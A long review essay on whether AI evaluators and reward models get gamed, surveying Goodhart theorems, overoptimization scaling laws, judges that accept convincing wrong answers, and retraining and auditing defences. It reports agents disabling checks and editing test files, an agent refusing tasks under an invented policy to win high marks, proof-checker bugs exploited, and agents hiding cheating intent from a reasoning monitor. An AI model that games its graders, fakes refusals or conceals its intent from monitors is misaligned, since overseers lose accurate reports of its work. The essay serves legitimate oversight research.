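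The first row shows the worst case, where the agent has fooled the evaluator and kept quiet. Suppose audits cover one such case in 100 and always detect the cheating. An agent with an impossible task can earn 1 point by cheating, so the penalty must be at least 99 points to remove the incentive to cheat. If the agent can appeal instead and expects to earn half a point on a fresh task, a penalty of 49 points is enough.

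An appeal increases the reward for honesty, which another barrier to cheating doesn't do. That would have mattered in the incident if Millidge's account of it is right. Appeals help less when the task is possible and cheating is simply easier. They also depend on the second-level evaluator, which Millidge acknowledges can be fooled too, and they don't rule out the shared blind spots that can develop when an evaluator and an agent train together.

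### How much time would better evaluators buy?

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute discussion of scalable oversight between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky co-authored a 2025 book on why superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Irving co-authored the original debate proposal. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Yudkowsky's claim is about what institutions can manage, so it could be true even if a sound method of oversight exists in principle.

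Irving has reason to defend the more hopeful position, as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. But in a separate comment on the theory of debate, Irving accepts that the experiments that followed the original debate paper were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can locate. Good results in such experiments are therefore little evidence that these arguments are rare. Irving hopes for more debates with human participants and for sets of questions designed to expose obfuscated arguments.

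In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's recent view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest while progress is accelerating. Christiano also told Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. If it arrived that soon, a few generations of models might not be much time.

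A defender of oversight can reply that an evaluator has to withstand only as much optimization as training applies, and nobody trains an agent on every possible plan. In the earlier example, if an evaluator wrongly gives top marks to one plan in a billion, a random search through a million plans has a 99.9% chance of finding no such plan. Buhl and colleagues make a related claim about debate. They argue that with the right rewards, retraining a system while it is in use keeps its goals close enough to the intended ones in low-stakes settings.

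This answers Millidge, at least for a given training run, because the prediction of certain failure is about unlimited optimization. It also turns the dispute into one about rates. If agents search ten times as many plans each year, an evaluator with one-thousandth as many errors delays failure by three years. Experiments can begin to measure the actual delay.

Continued training does less to answer Turner's argument. An agent that aims for high grades keeps searching for ways to get them whenever it makes a plan, even after training, and that search may be far wider than any its evaluator faced before. Continued training can correct the agent after an ordinary mistake, but it would come too late for a disastrous one.

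### Would an equally strong critic help?

Another reply is that the evaluator can improve along with the agent, since developers can train a critic from the same model. Turner considered a version of this and wasn't persuaded. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one, but perhaps not when the planner knows how the judge works and designed the plan to fool it. Turner suspects that a person couldn't reliably grade another person who cared only about the grade, and sees no reason why making both of them smarter would change that.

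Turner compares a single planner with a single grader, and leaves out the help a judge gets in a debate from an opponent as capable as the agent. That help answers Turner's argument for faults the judge can check once they are pointed out, such as the false solution in the algebra example.

A critic doesn't correct every fault in the judge. The critic also benefits from a favourable verdict, so if some way of putting things sways the judge regardless of the truth, both debaters have a reason to find it. The formal results on debate avoid this problem by assuming that the judge handles each small step correctly. One idea for relaxing the assumption is to trust people only on the kinds of question they usually get right, and have the protocol report uncertainty when a debate strays too far from them. That would limit the damage, but if the questions people most need answered all fall outside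 those kinds, the protocol would report uncertainty so often that nobody would use it.

A critic also can't supply the labels that Millidge says are missing. It can show that an agent removed a feature from a program, but the owners still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### The alternatives need evaluators too

Defenders of oversight can also point out that any method that trains an agent on feedback needs a source for it. The mother in Turner's example has to praise the right behaviour whichever child she hopes to raise. If she praises time spent near the gym, she may teach either child the wrong lesson.

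Turner agrees, and the essay explicitly exempts the use of an evaluator during training to make an agent care about diamonds themselves. This reply therefore doesn't answer Turner, because it defends the use of evaluators in training when the complaint was about agents that adopt the evaluator's verdict as their goal. It has more force against anyone who hopes to do without evaluators altogether, but Millidge doesn't, and the legal system Millidge proposes consists almost entirely of them. The reply also doesn't make oversight any more likely to work, since every method fails if they all need a good evaluator and nobody can build one.

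Turner's preferred outcome is hard to select for. As long as the mother is smarter than her children, both behave well and get good grades, so she can't use grades to favour the child who values the work. She would need cases in which the grade doesn't match the quality of the work, and she would have to know about them before the children did. Marks and colleagues could tell when their model was chasing approval because they had invented the 52 errors themselves, but developers who rely on a real evaluator don't have a list of its errors.

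## Is every fixed evaluator gamed, and how soon?

The case for an oversight league depends on the assumption that a capable enough agent can game any fixed evaluator, and Millidge predicts that it will, given enough training. Mathematicians have proved weaker results, about whether a score and the true goal can rank two behaviours differently. These results don't establish whether training will ever lead an agent to the worse behaviour.

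### When raising the score can never do harm

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a score and a true reward as a hackable pair if one behaviour can have a higher score but a lower true reward than another. If this is impossible, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can raise its score in any way without doing worse at the real task.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the score counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply decides which rooms to clean, this score is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while leaving fewer rooms clean. A score that counts only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers two clean rooms.

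Now suppose the robot can also act at random. One robot cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing else, so it averages a score of 0.5 and half a clean room. Another cleans the kitchen every day, so it scores 0 but cleans one room. The worse robot gets the higher score, so the score is no longer safe.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, even within a small range, and neither the score nor the true reward is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rank every behaviour in the same order. This is because an agent's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing, and if two such sums have different weights, some small change will usually raise one and lower the other. For example, the robot could clean the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points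 less often, which would raise its score by 0.01 and lower the number of clean rooms by 0.01. The result still holds for agents that already score close to the maximum, or that hardly ever act at random, because they can still make small changes like this one.

The result changes if the agent can choose from only finitely many behaviours, such as a list of fixed plans. For any true reward, there is then a safe score that isn't constant and doesn't simply copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out. Each behaviour can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and these points must not all lie on one line. If they did, every reward would rise steadily along the line, fall steadily or stay flat, so any two rewards would rank the behaviours in the same order or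 in reverse order, unless at least one of them was constant.

Language models pick each word from a probability distribution that training adjusts in small steps, so they are closer to the robot that acts at random. Developers also can't use the proof for the finite case to find a safe score unless they know the true reward, because the proof works by altering that reward until two behaviours tie.

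But the definition is very strict, arguably too strict by Skalse and colleagues' own account. One misranked pair of behaviours makes a score hackable, no matter how small the difference or how unlikely the agent is to come across the pair. The pair could even be an ordinary behaviour and a wonderful one that the score undervalues, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

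*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition that is closer to what developers worry about. It counts a result as reward hacking only if the agent ends up with less true reward than some ordinary starting behaviour would get. In a traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but an agent that pursues average speed can leave everyone worse off than typical human driving does. Under this definition, "how soon?" can be measured as the amount of optimization it takes to push the agent's true reward below that of the starting behaviour.

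### How much searching it takes

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they treated the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. They trained smaller reward models on those preferences and used the smaller models as fixed evaluators.

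The simplest way to optimize against an evaluator is best-of-n sampling, in which the agent writes n answers and the evaluator picks its favourite. The larger n is, the harder the search. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the agent from the starting model by the KL divergence, which is zero if the two give every answer with the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true quality of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, followed the formula

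d(a − bd).

The numbers a and b depend on the evaluator. The first part of the formula is the benefit of choosing better answers, and the second is the growing cost of choosing answers that the evaluator overrates. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
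| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers. Quality peaks at 147 answers and falls back to its starting level at about 24 million. If a better evaluator halved b to 0.125, quality would peak at 24 million answers and return to its starting level at about 10²⁸. A moderate improvement in the evaluator can therefore allow far more sampling before quality declines.

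Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted what happened in searches of up to 60,000, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b log d), and used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. A safe value of d for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

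A larger agent didn't game the evaluator sooner. Agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same KL divergence. More preference data helped, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained evaluators with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gain in true quality grew roughly in proportion to

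√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Once K is well past log M, the evaluator has no more information to give, and further optimization risks making the agent worse.

For 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6. Doubling log M would take 90 billion comparisons (300,000 squared) and raise the best achievable gain by only 41%. This evidence suggests that the extra human labels Millidge hoped might generalise widely would always help, but that the added benefit would soon become small.

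### Judges that accept convincing mistakes

Those experiments treated one model's verdicts as the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used an answer key instead, called the hidden anchor. The agent was Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. For each grade-school maths problem, it wrote four answers and then judged them itself without the key, which Zhou used only to check the results. Training made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The format discouraged the agent from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low.

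| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that are right | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers a panel of three judges accepts | 44% | 55% |

The panel combined models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and accepted an answer only if all three did. Its 55% comes from the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65%. After training, the panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and in 117 of those cases no judge had accepted the agent's earlier answer. The agent had trained against the Qwen judge alone, so the judges evidently shared weaknesses.

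Training the agent made the Qwen judge less reliable, as with the careless squarings in the algebra example. Youden's J for the judge fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

Using the whole panel to set the reward made the problem worse. The panel went from accepting 41% of wrong answers to accepting 73%, and a larger judge not used in training went from 56% to 85%. The same training method produced no such increase when the reward came from exact matches to an answer key.

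The agent learned to game the evaluator after only about a thousand judged answers, or about two rounds of 128 problems with four answers each. In a separate test on programming problems, gaming occurred without any training. When a judge picked the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap between how often it approved its pick and how often that pick worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

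The setting favoured gaming, though, because about 80% of the answers were wrong, and a judge can't overstate an agent's accuracy by more than that share. When the agents could reason first, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the judge overstated their accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. Zhou also repeated the experiment with a Gemma model as both agent and judge, and two of the five runs showed no inflation.

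A small change to the judge's procedure nearly eliminated the problem. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer before deciding, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the agent's answer. Zhou used that judge, which was still a fixed evaluator, for training, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs.

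However, this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. When a weaker model judged programs that it mostly couldn't write, committing to its own solution first made it a slightly worse judge. The remedy also needs answers that a program can match exactly. It works best when the judge could have done the task itself, which is usually not true of the tasks scalable oversight is meant for.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason at length before scoring with judges that score immediately, on work that has no single right answer. The gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 examples from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores, and some also learned to imitate its written reasoning. Each of these smaller models then served as the fixed judge for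 training other models.

Every agent trained by a judge that didn't reason ended up gaming it. The judge's marks rose towards 9 while the gold standard's fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Agents trained by judges that had learned the gold standard's reasoning looked much better, because the gold standard also gave them high marks. Tests of the judges before they trained agents hadn't predicted this difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had a detailed marking guide but didn't reason agreed with the gold standard slightly more than a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet agents still gamed it.

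The researchers then read what one of the successful agents had written. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the agent refused, saying that platform policy forbade writing essays. It added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct and an invented policy banning that exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy.

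The trick kept working on the gold-standard judge even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. GPT-4.1 preferred the agent's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the agent, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, above Gemini 2.5 on a popular benchmark. Agents built on two other small models scored much lower on that benchmark, so the trick may depend on the starting model.

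The result also casts some doubt on experiments that use a large model as ground truth. By the standard of Gao and colleagues, this agent succeeded, because its gold score rose and stayed up. But these experiments can miss gaming that also fools the gold-standard model.

### Loopholes in automatic tests

An agent can't flatter an automated test, but the test may not check what its designers intended. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched the centre's old evaluation records for cheating. They distinguish looking up the solution from grader gaming, in which an agent exploits a gap in the automatic scoring.

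In one test, agents had to exploit a known software flaw to make a server stop responding, but the scoring program checked only whether the server responded. GPT-4o ignored the flaw and kept sending the server random data until it went down. Agents succeeded through tricks of this kind in at least 4.8% of the records for that set of tests. In one task from a set of software repairs, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it disabled the check instead. At least 0.2% of the records for that set involved grader gaming.

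Agents tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded, according to NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations*. Some agents edited the test files, for example, but the scoring system restored the originals before grading. So designers can permanently close a particular loophole once they know about it.

These low rates don't show that the graders would stay reliable during training, because the agents weren't learning from the scores. In another experiment that NIST describes, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made benchmark tasks impossible, so that any pass had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Gao and colleagues found no such effect of model size, perhaps because their agents could only write text. An agent that can run commands has more ways to exploit its test, and a more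 capable one is better at finding them.

### Can an agent game a proof checker?

Some fixed evaluators don't seem to have this weakness. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that however intelligent a system becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", and that checking a proof takes little computation. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, so a confident tone makes no difference. If the kernel is correct, an agent that is more capable or searches harder will find more of the proofs the developers asked for, but it won't find a proof of anything false.

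They may have asked for the wrong thing, however. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) separates the job of writing a formal statement that captures the intended meaning from the job of proving it. Lean guarantees only the proof. In the algebra example, the agent claimed that √(x + 6) = x has the solutions 3 and −2. Consider two ways to formalise this:

- If √(x + 6) = x, then x is 3 or −2.
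- √(x + 6) = x if and only if x is 3 or −2.

The first statement is true. It only rules out other solutions, and the agent's squaring proves that. The second is false because −2 is not a solution. A developer who means the second but writes the first will reward the wrong answer, because the agent's proof of the first is valid.

People can guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. One participant in a forum discussion, *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible. Checking the statement is harder when it has to describe everything a piece of software should do. kirancodes.me (2026) reports on a file-compression program that its developers had proved correct in Lean. An automatic search for crashes still found that a malicious file could disable it, because the program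 used a size written in the file without checking it, and nobody had specified that it should check.

The checker is also software and has bugs. In January 2026, the same forum participant knew of no holes in Lean's kernel. On 22 July, the developers fixed a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026, release notes). Patrick Hulin had found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug didn't affect the procedure that Lean recommends for proofs from untrusted sources.

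On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, which AI had helped to produce and which Lean accepted because of a second bug. The developers released a fix an hour after the bug was reported, according to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug, but Lean's notes say that Kumar exploited a different one in nanoda at the same time. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a flaw outside the kernel could make Lean appear to approve a nonsensical proof.

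In those cases, people were looking for bugs or showing how to exploit them, but at least one trained agent has found a flaw too. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a flaw in Lean 4.9.0. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether models will learn to exploit Lean's bugs. Max is betting that they will, and points out that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat and that companies have strong financial reasons to train on formal proofs.

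Max may well win, but flaws in a proof checker are easier to deal with than flaws in a judge of essays. The rules of logic determine what the kernel should have done, so a bug has a definite repair. Nobody can write a similar repair for a judge that mistakes confidence for quality. A second checker written by other people also adds protection, because an agent then has to find a flaw in each. Kumar did that, but it is harder than finding one mistake that several judges share. A checker that developers keep repairing isn't strictly fixed, though the standard it enforces is.

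### The version of the claim that survives

Some fixed evaluators can't be gamed, however capable the agent is. If a proof checker is correct and the formal statement matches what people meant, no agent can get a false theorem accepted. An answer key is also safe when only the final answer matters. In both cases, someone has specified exactly what counts as success before training starts.

For most work, such as essays, research plans or advice, nobody can do that. A fixed evaluator then has to rely on something that usually goes along with quality, and it will overrate some bad work. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues makes it very likely that such errors exist, and the experiments show that ordinary training often finds them, though two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no gaming. There is no general figure for how soon gaming starts. It took about a thousand judged answers in Zhou's main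 experiment and around a thousand training steps in Liu and colleagues' experiment. When an agent is usually right, its judge has few chances to make such errors.

Gaming can begin before the agent overtakes its evaluator, contrary to Bricman's assumption. An 8-billion-parameter model fooled GPT-4.1, and after training, Zhou's agent got a judge more than three times its size to accept 77% of its wrong answers. The agents succeeded because they had many attempts at a judge with similar weaknesses, not because they were more capable than these judges in any ordinary sense. Bricman can accommodate this by defining an evaluator's capability as its ability to prevent gaming, but developers then can't tell from an evaluator's size or test scores whether it is ahead of the agent.

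## Does an evaluator that is retrained keep pace?

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the agent wrote. As training changes the agent, its new answers look less and less like those examples. The algebra judge became outdated in this way when the agent's errors changed from arithmetic slips, which the judge caught, to careless squaring, which it missed.

The usual penalty for straying from the starting behaviour slows this drift. But *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that the penalty doesn't repair a reward that is out of date or exploitable. Developers have to change the evaluator to fix that.

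### How quickly judges age

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues measured how well judges trained on older models' answers assess those of newer models. They used two datasets with known answers: DeepScaleR, which has about 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. On the maths problems, four older models were right on 17% to 26% of attempts and five newer ones on 42% to 50%. A judge saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

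Each judge was one of three base models trained with one of three recipes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate a teacher model's correct judgments. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer the teacher's correct judgments to its incorrect ones. The third recipe combines the two.

On the maths problems, all nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did better on those than on old ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge. The results on MMLU-Pro were similar.

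Developers can also keep training an old judge instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the maths problems. Continued training recovered 3.7 of the 7.0 points that starting again would have gained for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.7 of 4.4 for Mistral-24B and all 4.3 for Ministral-8B. New questions were a bigger problem than new answers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points.

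The judges lost only a few points on the newer models, but nobody had trained those models to fool them. Zhou's agent trained on its judge's verdicts, and the judge became much less reliable within two rounds.

Training against a frozen evaluator doesn't always make it less accurate, however. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested a frozen scoring model on the agent's own answers at successive points in six training runs. The AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random good answer above a random bad one (0.5 for guessing), didn't change significantly in five runs. In the sixth it fell from 0.968 to 0.932, while the share of answers the agent finished dropped from 36% to 2%. But even in the other five runs, the best cut-off for a pass moved between 0.33 and 0.64, while the cut-off in use stayed at 0.52. A frozen model can therefore keep ranking answers well and still pass too many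 of them.

### What retraining recovers

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained a reward model over four rounds. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large model, here with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. In each round, the current agent wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the large model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model learned from these choices. The agent then trained against the new reward model.

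With only the first reward model, the agent's true score fell sharply and became negative once its behaviour had moved far enough from where it started. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive at the same distance, and the reward model's scores were closer to the true ones. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some gaming remained after the fourth under every design Wolf and colleagues tried.

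Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. This result may depend on the stand-in judge's preferences never changing. *Controllable AI* describes research on preferences that drift over time, where giving old comparisons less weight works better. Developers with human judges may have to compromise, because old comparisons still help the reward model detect old tricks but may no longer reflect what people want.

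A better evaluator also couldn't always correct an agent that had already gone wrong. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the agent from its original state in every round. When they instead carried the same agent over from round to round, it gamed the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had narrowed the range of answers it gave, so the better reward model had few good ones to reinforce.

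The evaluator can also be updated much more often. In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI designer revises the scoring system every five training steps, while the judging model stays the same. The designer reads the agent's latest answers and their scores, looks for a weakness and proposes several changes to the criteria, how the judge scores them or how the scores are combined. The system tries each change on the same recent answers and adopts the best one, or none if none helps.

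Before training, 7.7% of the agent's answers on writing tasks showed signs of reward hacking. Training with fixed criteria raised this to about 14%, while training with the evolving system lowered it to 6.5%. On role play, the agent's quality score fell slightly with fixed criteria, from 60.9 to about 60, and rose to 65.7 with the evolving system.

Li and colleagues then trained a new agent with the final scoring system in place from the start, and its role-play score was only 60.6. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing the criteria as the agent changed, and developers could not have gotten all of it by writing the final criteria in advance. The quality scores came from three AI judges, which may share weaknesses. The hacking figures cover only patterns the researchers had listed beforehand, though they hid the list from the designer.

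### An auditor trained against a hacker

If a weakness is discovered only when the agent finds it, the agent may already have learned to exploit it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to look for weaknesses first, and keep the reward model frozen throughout.

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly and that a second model, the Auditor, takes for genuine.
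2. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Its good examples are answers that people preferred, and its bad examples are suspicious answers from the Hacker.
3. The two take turns. The Hacker usually gets five updates for each one of the Auditor's, and after a warm-up the Auditor learns only when the Hacker is getting past it. The Auditor also practises on stored attacks that had fooled it.
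4. The Auditor is then frozen, and training of the real agent begins. The agent's reward is the reward model's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability.

Only some of the Hacker's answers are bad, so the method has to choose which ones to use as bad examples. It looks for answers that score higher than the one people preferred but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the rejected answer 1 and the Hacker's answer 4. The excess is (4 − 2)/(2 − 1) = 2. The method then compares two directions in the reward model's internal activity, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. A similarity of 0.9 between them gives a suspicion score of (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 1.8 and makes the answer much more likely to become a bad example.

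In a test on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With the power set to 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. GPT-4, which saw only the text, separated the groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model's internal activity therefore contained information about exploitation that was not reflected in its scores.

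Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of gaming on three language models. The first was sycophancy, or giving in to a user who is wrong. The second was padding answers to make them longer, and the third was satisfying visible software tests without solving the general problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Before training | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
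|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of software tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Programs that pass held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the gaming with almost no loss of helpfulness. It also did better than the other defences in the study, which included averaging several reward models and penalising drift more strongly.

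Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers helped, but less than using the Auditor. Beigi and colleagues say this is because an agent can eventually get around a one-time repair, whereas the Auditor responds throughout training. That explanation is doubtful because the Auditor is also frozen while the agent trains, and both it and the retrained reward model score each new answer. The Auditor more likely did better because it uses internal information that the reward model's score discards. The experiment is good evidence for training an evaluator against an adversary before using it, but it doesn't test an evaluator that keeps learning alongside the real agent.

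Gaming spread from one kind of task to another. A Hacker trained only to game software tests became more sycophantic, giving in to users 58.7% of the time instead of 36.2%. Training on sycophancy raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padding, and one trained on padding could detect sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between software test gaming and either of the other two was not much better than guessing, with an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor trained on sycophancy still cut test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but one trained on test gaming cut it to 19.6%. Developers can therefore expect only partial protection against kinds of gaming they didn't anticipate when training the Auditor.

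The method also can't correct mistakes in the original preference data. If people preferred confident answers, right or wrong, the Auditor would learn from those preferences too.

### When both sides learn the same mistake

An evaluator that learns from the agent's answers needs a way to tell which ones are good. If it relies on its own earlier verdicts, it can repeat a mistake while the agent learns to give more answers that contain it. For example, the algebra judge might come to treat squaring both sides of an equation as always safe, and the agent would learn to use that step more often. They would agree on the resulting wrong solutions, and nothing in their training would reveal the error.

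Wang and colleagues call this a severe risk of letting an evaluator and an agent adapt to each other without outside grounding. They also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read an agent's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When training made more direct use of the monitor, the agent could learn to keep cheating while leaving its intention out of the reasoning. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, as it would if the agent had stopped cheating.

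For evidence that a self-made reward isn't enough, the survey cites Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, who used a single 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and evaluator. Its training mixed three kinds of task:

- On maths and programming problems, an automatic check supplied the reward.
- On sets of answers that people or AI models had already ranked, the model gave its own scores and earned more the closer its order came to the existing one. With three answers there are three pairs, so getting two pairs right and one wrong earns (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33.
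- On open-ended requests, the model wrote eight answers, scored them itself and trained on those scores.

Only the third kind of task had no outside check. Lu and colleagues varied the mixture and measured how well the model judged answers on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models:

| Training | Judging score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Checked problems and self-scored requests | 62.4 |
| Ranked answers and self-scored requests | 84.7 |
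| Ranked answers and checked problems | 85.2 |
| Separate judge trained on ranked answers | 83.6 |

Without ranked answers, the model never became a good judge. But its score as a judge rose from 57.2 to 62.4, so the experiment doesn't show a good evaluator getting worse or settling on a shortcut with the agent. To show that, researchers would have to track an evaluator's accuracy during joint training and see it fall while the scores it gave the agent rose. Lu and colleagues conclude that human preference data appears essential, but some of their rankings came from AI models, so their results support the narrower claim that the evaluator needs rankings from outside the training loop.

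Automatic checks on maths and programming weren't enough to make the model a good judge in general, so checks in one area may not help much with judging in another. When the training data also included ranked answers, letting the model score its own answers did no obvious harm.

### Three ways to anchor an evaluator

| Anchor | Main cost | Failure it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | People's time in every round | The evaluator goes out of date or adopts the agent's mistakes | Mistakes that people make too |
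| Held-out checks with known answers | Writing and renewing the tests | Developers adopt an update that makes the evaluator worse | Faults in work that nobody can check |
| Past opponents | Storage and extra computing | The evaluator forgets old tricks | New tricks |

Fresh labels help the most but soon become expensive. At Lambert's estimate of at least a dollar per human comparison, human labels for all four of Wolf's rounds would have cost about $4,000. Collecting 1,000 labels every five steps, the interval Li and colleagues used, would take 1.2 million labels over 6,000 steps.

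Held-out checks need fewer labels than retraining because they only measure the evaluator. They still have to be fairly large. If a judge is 74% accurate on 1,000 test answers, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so developers would notice a drop of six points but could easily miss a drop of one. The answers also have to come from the current agent, or the test will go out of date along with the evaluator. Even a rougher check helps, such as the option to reject every proposed change. When Li and colleagues removed that option from their system, its role-play score fell from 65.7 to 63.9.

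Developers can also make a reliable check part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does this because an agent had learned to raise its score from an AI judge by praising itself. A fraction of the reward comes from a rule-based test that self-praise can't influence. But the agent then trains against that test, so developers need a different one to measure whether the evaluator is still accurate.

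Practising against past opponents uses the fewest resources of the three. When Beigi and colleagues raised the number of stored attacks from 250 to 1,000, gaming of software tests fell from 25.0% to 18.4%. Storing 2,000 reduced it only slightly further, to 18.1%. This is consistent with AlphaStar, where training against past opponents helped prevent forgetting. But stored attacks keep their original labels, so reusing them can also preserve old labelling mistakes.

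### How the oversight league's assumptions hold up

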